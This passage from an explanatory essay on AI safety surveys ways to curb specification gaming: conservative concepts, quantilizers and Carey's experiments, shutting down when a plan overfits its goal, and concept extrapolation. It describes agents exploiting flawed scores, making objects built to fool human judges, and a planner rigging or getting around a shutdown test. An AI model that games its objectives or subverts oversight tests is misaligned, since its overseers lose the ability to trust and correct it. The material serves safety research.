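which is highest when the two summaries match. Training chooses $\varphi$ so that it helps predict what the system would observe after further actions. A photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera then gets a different summary from a real sandwich, because moving the camera would expose the trick. But a system that fed itself a perfect virtual reality would predict the same observations as one in a room with a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring the summary to change slowly over time, so that it can't jump to a match when the illusion begins. They offer this as a direction for research.

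Narrow concepts also exclude good things. A conservative system would not make a burrito with a filling that none of the five examples had, even if it would be excellent. Such a system would also avoid unusual methods. Arbital describes a conservative planner that would buy ingredients and cook them even if it could build a burrito with tiny machines. If the unusual method were better, the planner could flag that step and let the user decide, but the user might approve a step whose danger was hard to see.

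A narrowed concept still has edges, and an optimiser can search within it for the instance that best suits some other aim. Suppose all the training stones in the diamond factory had less than 0.8% impurity. A conservative agent that also tried to cut costs would make stones with nearly 0.8% impurity. Narrowing works here because the edge of the concept now lies within what the designers would accept. It wouldn't help with a contaminant that the agent's concept left out.

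In Arbital's example, an agent with a conservative concept of smiles might require smiles to be on real human heads experiencing pleasure, so it would make no molecular smiley faces. If it also planned conservatively, it might produce the smiles with existing drugs such as heroin and breed more people through ordinary pregnancy. This outcome would be closer to what its designers wanted, but still terrible. Arbital presents conservatism as one safeguard among several and reports no experiment.

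### Most burrito-like or most probably a burrito

In a comment on the burrito problem, Paul Christiano (2016) suggested that a separate rule for conservatism might be unnecessary. He proposed that the system keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean, then make the object most likely to be a burrito instead of the most burrito-like object.

Suppose the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale. The system gives a 60% probability to the rule "anything that isn't stale" and 40% to "about as fresh as the examples". (The figures are invented.)

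| Object | Freshness score | Probability that it is a burrito |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stale burrito | −2 | 0% |
| Ordinary fresh burrito | 3 | 100% |
| Strange object with every trace of staleness removed | 9 | 60% |

A system that maximises the score makes the strange object, but one that maximises the probability makes the ordinary burrito because both rules accept it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this works only if the system generates the rule that a burrito can be too fresh, since otherwise it has no reason to prefer the ordinary burrito. He also worried that a system might learn to predict how people classify burritos, then make a weird object whose appearance would make people absolutely certain it was a burrito. He acknowledged that a system able to generate enough possible rules might become conservative automatically, but thought it could be easier to build conservatism directly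 into systems that are only somewhat more capable than humans.

Christiano thought that the learning system should do this work itself. His second definition of the target is whatever a stated procedure would identify as a burrito. Under that definition, a system that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can earn a high reward by making only things that fit it, so it has an incentive to be cautious without being told to. That incentive exists only if the procedure catches bad burritos, so the difficulty shifts to the procedure's judgment. Neither comment includes a test.

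### Quantilizers

A system can also leave the concept unchanged and optimise less strongly. One way is to accept any plan that is good enough, though this doesn't exclude extreme plans. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% certainty. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the target.

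Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design that chooses at random among the better options (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

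Suppose a heap holds 1,000 apples, and the only rotten one has the highest score. A maximiser always takes the rotten apple. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks at random from the top 100, so it takes the rotten one 1% of the time. Picking from the whole heap would do so 0.1% of the time. (*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a heap of apples to make the same point.)

More generally, if the base distribution $D$ gives an action $a$ a probability $D(a)$, a quantilizer $Q$ can raise that probability by at most a factor of $1/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

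$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}[c(a)] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[c(a)]$$

With $q = 0.1$, the expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution. The bound doesn't require knowing which actions are costly, so it also covers failures that no search has found. Best-of-10 sampling has the same tenfold limit.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary actions are dangerous, a tenfold increase may be unacceptable, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. The bound also weakens with repeated use. If a system quantilizes each of ten steps in a plan separately with $q = 0.1$, the probability of a bad sequence could rise by a factor of $10^{10}$. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

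Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization in three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed score. In one, the designer wanted a robot to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a robot that leaned over and fell. Carey's quantilizers instead imitated only the human demonstrations with the highest scores.

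The quantilisers outperformed the maximiser in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only on the hopping task, and only with the strictest setting, $q = 0.01$. On the other two tasks, a car stuck between hills and a pinball game, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from staying close to human behaviour.

In theory, quantilizers should have worked best in the pinball game. Carey shows that a quantilizer has a useful guarantee when the score can't understate true performance by more than a fixed amount, which was true of pinball but not of the other two tasks. If the score can't understate performance at all, and the demonstrations perform on average at most $k$ points worse than they score, then a quantilizer performs on average at most $k/q$ points worse than it scores. For example, if $k = 0.5$ and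 $q = 0.1$, this limit is 5 points. The networks in the experiment only approximated a quantilizer, which may be one reason the results didn't match the theory.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the amount of optimisation is probably not worthwhile, because it weakens all of an agent's planning, good and bad. It recommends instead limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning, and cites experiments in which this prevented language-model agents from learning multi-step tricks. This limit would not remove an error that earns a high score immediately, such as triple spacing.

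### Stopping when a plan overfits its goal

Developers could optimise normally but stop when the result starts to exploit the score. The essay *Detect Goodhart and shut down* compares this with checking a model on data held back from training. It proposes describing a goal in several overlapping ways, optimising for some of the descriptions, and using the rest as a test.

For a system asked to bring coffee, the goal might be "hot coffee on the user's desk in five minutes". The test might require normal energy use in the building, no loud noises, and no change in the number of people inside. If a plan delivers the coffee but fails the test, it has probably exploited a gap in the goal, so the system shuts down.

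If developers keep rewriting the goal until the plan passes, they are in effect training on the test. A planner that has information about the test may also try to get around it. The essay therefore proposes making the goal conditional, so that the agent pursues the coffee if the goal is correctly specified and shuts down otherwise. The agent would run the test to get an accurate answer about which case applies. If it could still rig the test, placing a higher value on shutting down would lead it to rig the result in favor of shutdown.

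One commenter objected that people want clever, unexpected solutions, and that these differ from exploits only in whether people like the outcome. The essay's author replied that an exploit relies on a gap between the stated goal and the real one. A test of things people really want would therefore accept good surprises. This seems right for the noise test, but the essay's list also requires the system to use the kitchen kettle, which would rule out a good cup from a café.

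Another commenter questioned the medical comparison, arguing that patients want the truth because they care about their health, whereas an agent has a similar reason to want the truth only if it already cares about what people really want. The scheme has not been tested in an experiment.

Developers can use a simpler version with reward models by holding back a second scorer and stopping optimization when its score starts to fall, as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. This won't catch errors that both scorers share.

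### Asking people when a concept stops applying

A system that detects an ambiguous case can ask about it. Taylor and colleagues describe KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning, in which the learner keeps every rule that is still plausible, classifies an input only when all those rules agree, and otherwise asks a person. The researchers suggest that a conservative concept could be the set of inputs that every plausible rule accepts.

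With 1,000 possible rules and accurate answers, each question eliminates at least one rule, so the learner asks at most 999 questions. It also makes no mistakes, provided that one of its rules is correct. If none of the rules covers ricin, they may all accept the poisoned burrito, and the learner won't ask about it. As of 2016, efficient versions of this method existed only for simple sets of rules, not for anything as complex as a neural network.

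Stuart Armstrong's concept extrapolation produces new candidate goals when the world changes. On the AXRP podcast, he describes a system rewarded for images of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them. In training, the expression and the word always go together, so either could be the goal. Once the system is shown frowning people labelled "happy", it should detect that the two no longer go together and produce a candidate goal for each.

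New images don't need labels to be useful here. Armstrong gives the example of pictures that show either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. Hundreds of features in these pictures, including every curve, could identify the digit. If new pictures show a zero above a one, people can choose whether the top or the bottom digit matters without considering every curve.

*CoinRun* (2023) tested this on the game with the misplaced coins. An agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then practised without rewards on levels with the coin elsewhere. Its algorithm, ACE, produced two candidate goals, and a single bit identified the right one. The agent then went back for coins that the standard agent left behind. A "prudent" version, which didn't get the extra bit, maximised the average of the two candidate rewards.

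Averaging suits this game because an agent can usually collect the coin and also reach the end, but it would work badly if the candidate goals conflicted. Choosing among 1,000 candidates would take only about ten yes-or-no answers if each answer ruled out half of those remaining. However, people may disagree about the answers, and some concepts have more than one reasonable extension. Armstrong points out that "temperature" led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how heat feels. He thinks that how well extrapolation will work for human values is mainly an experimental question.

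The CoinRun agent also practised on levels where the coin was not at the end. A system that had never been given triple-spaced text would have nothing to prompt a question about spacing.
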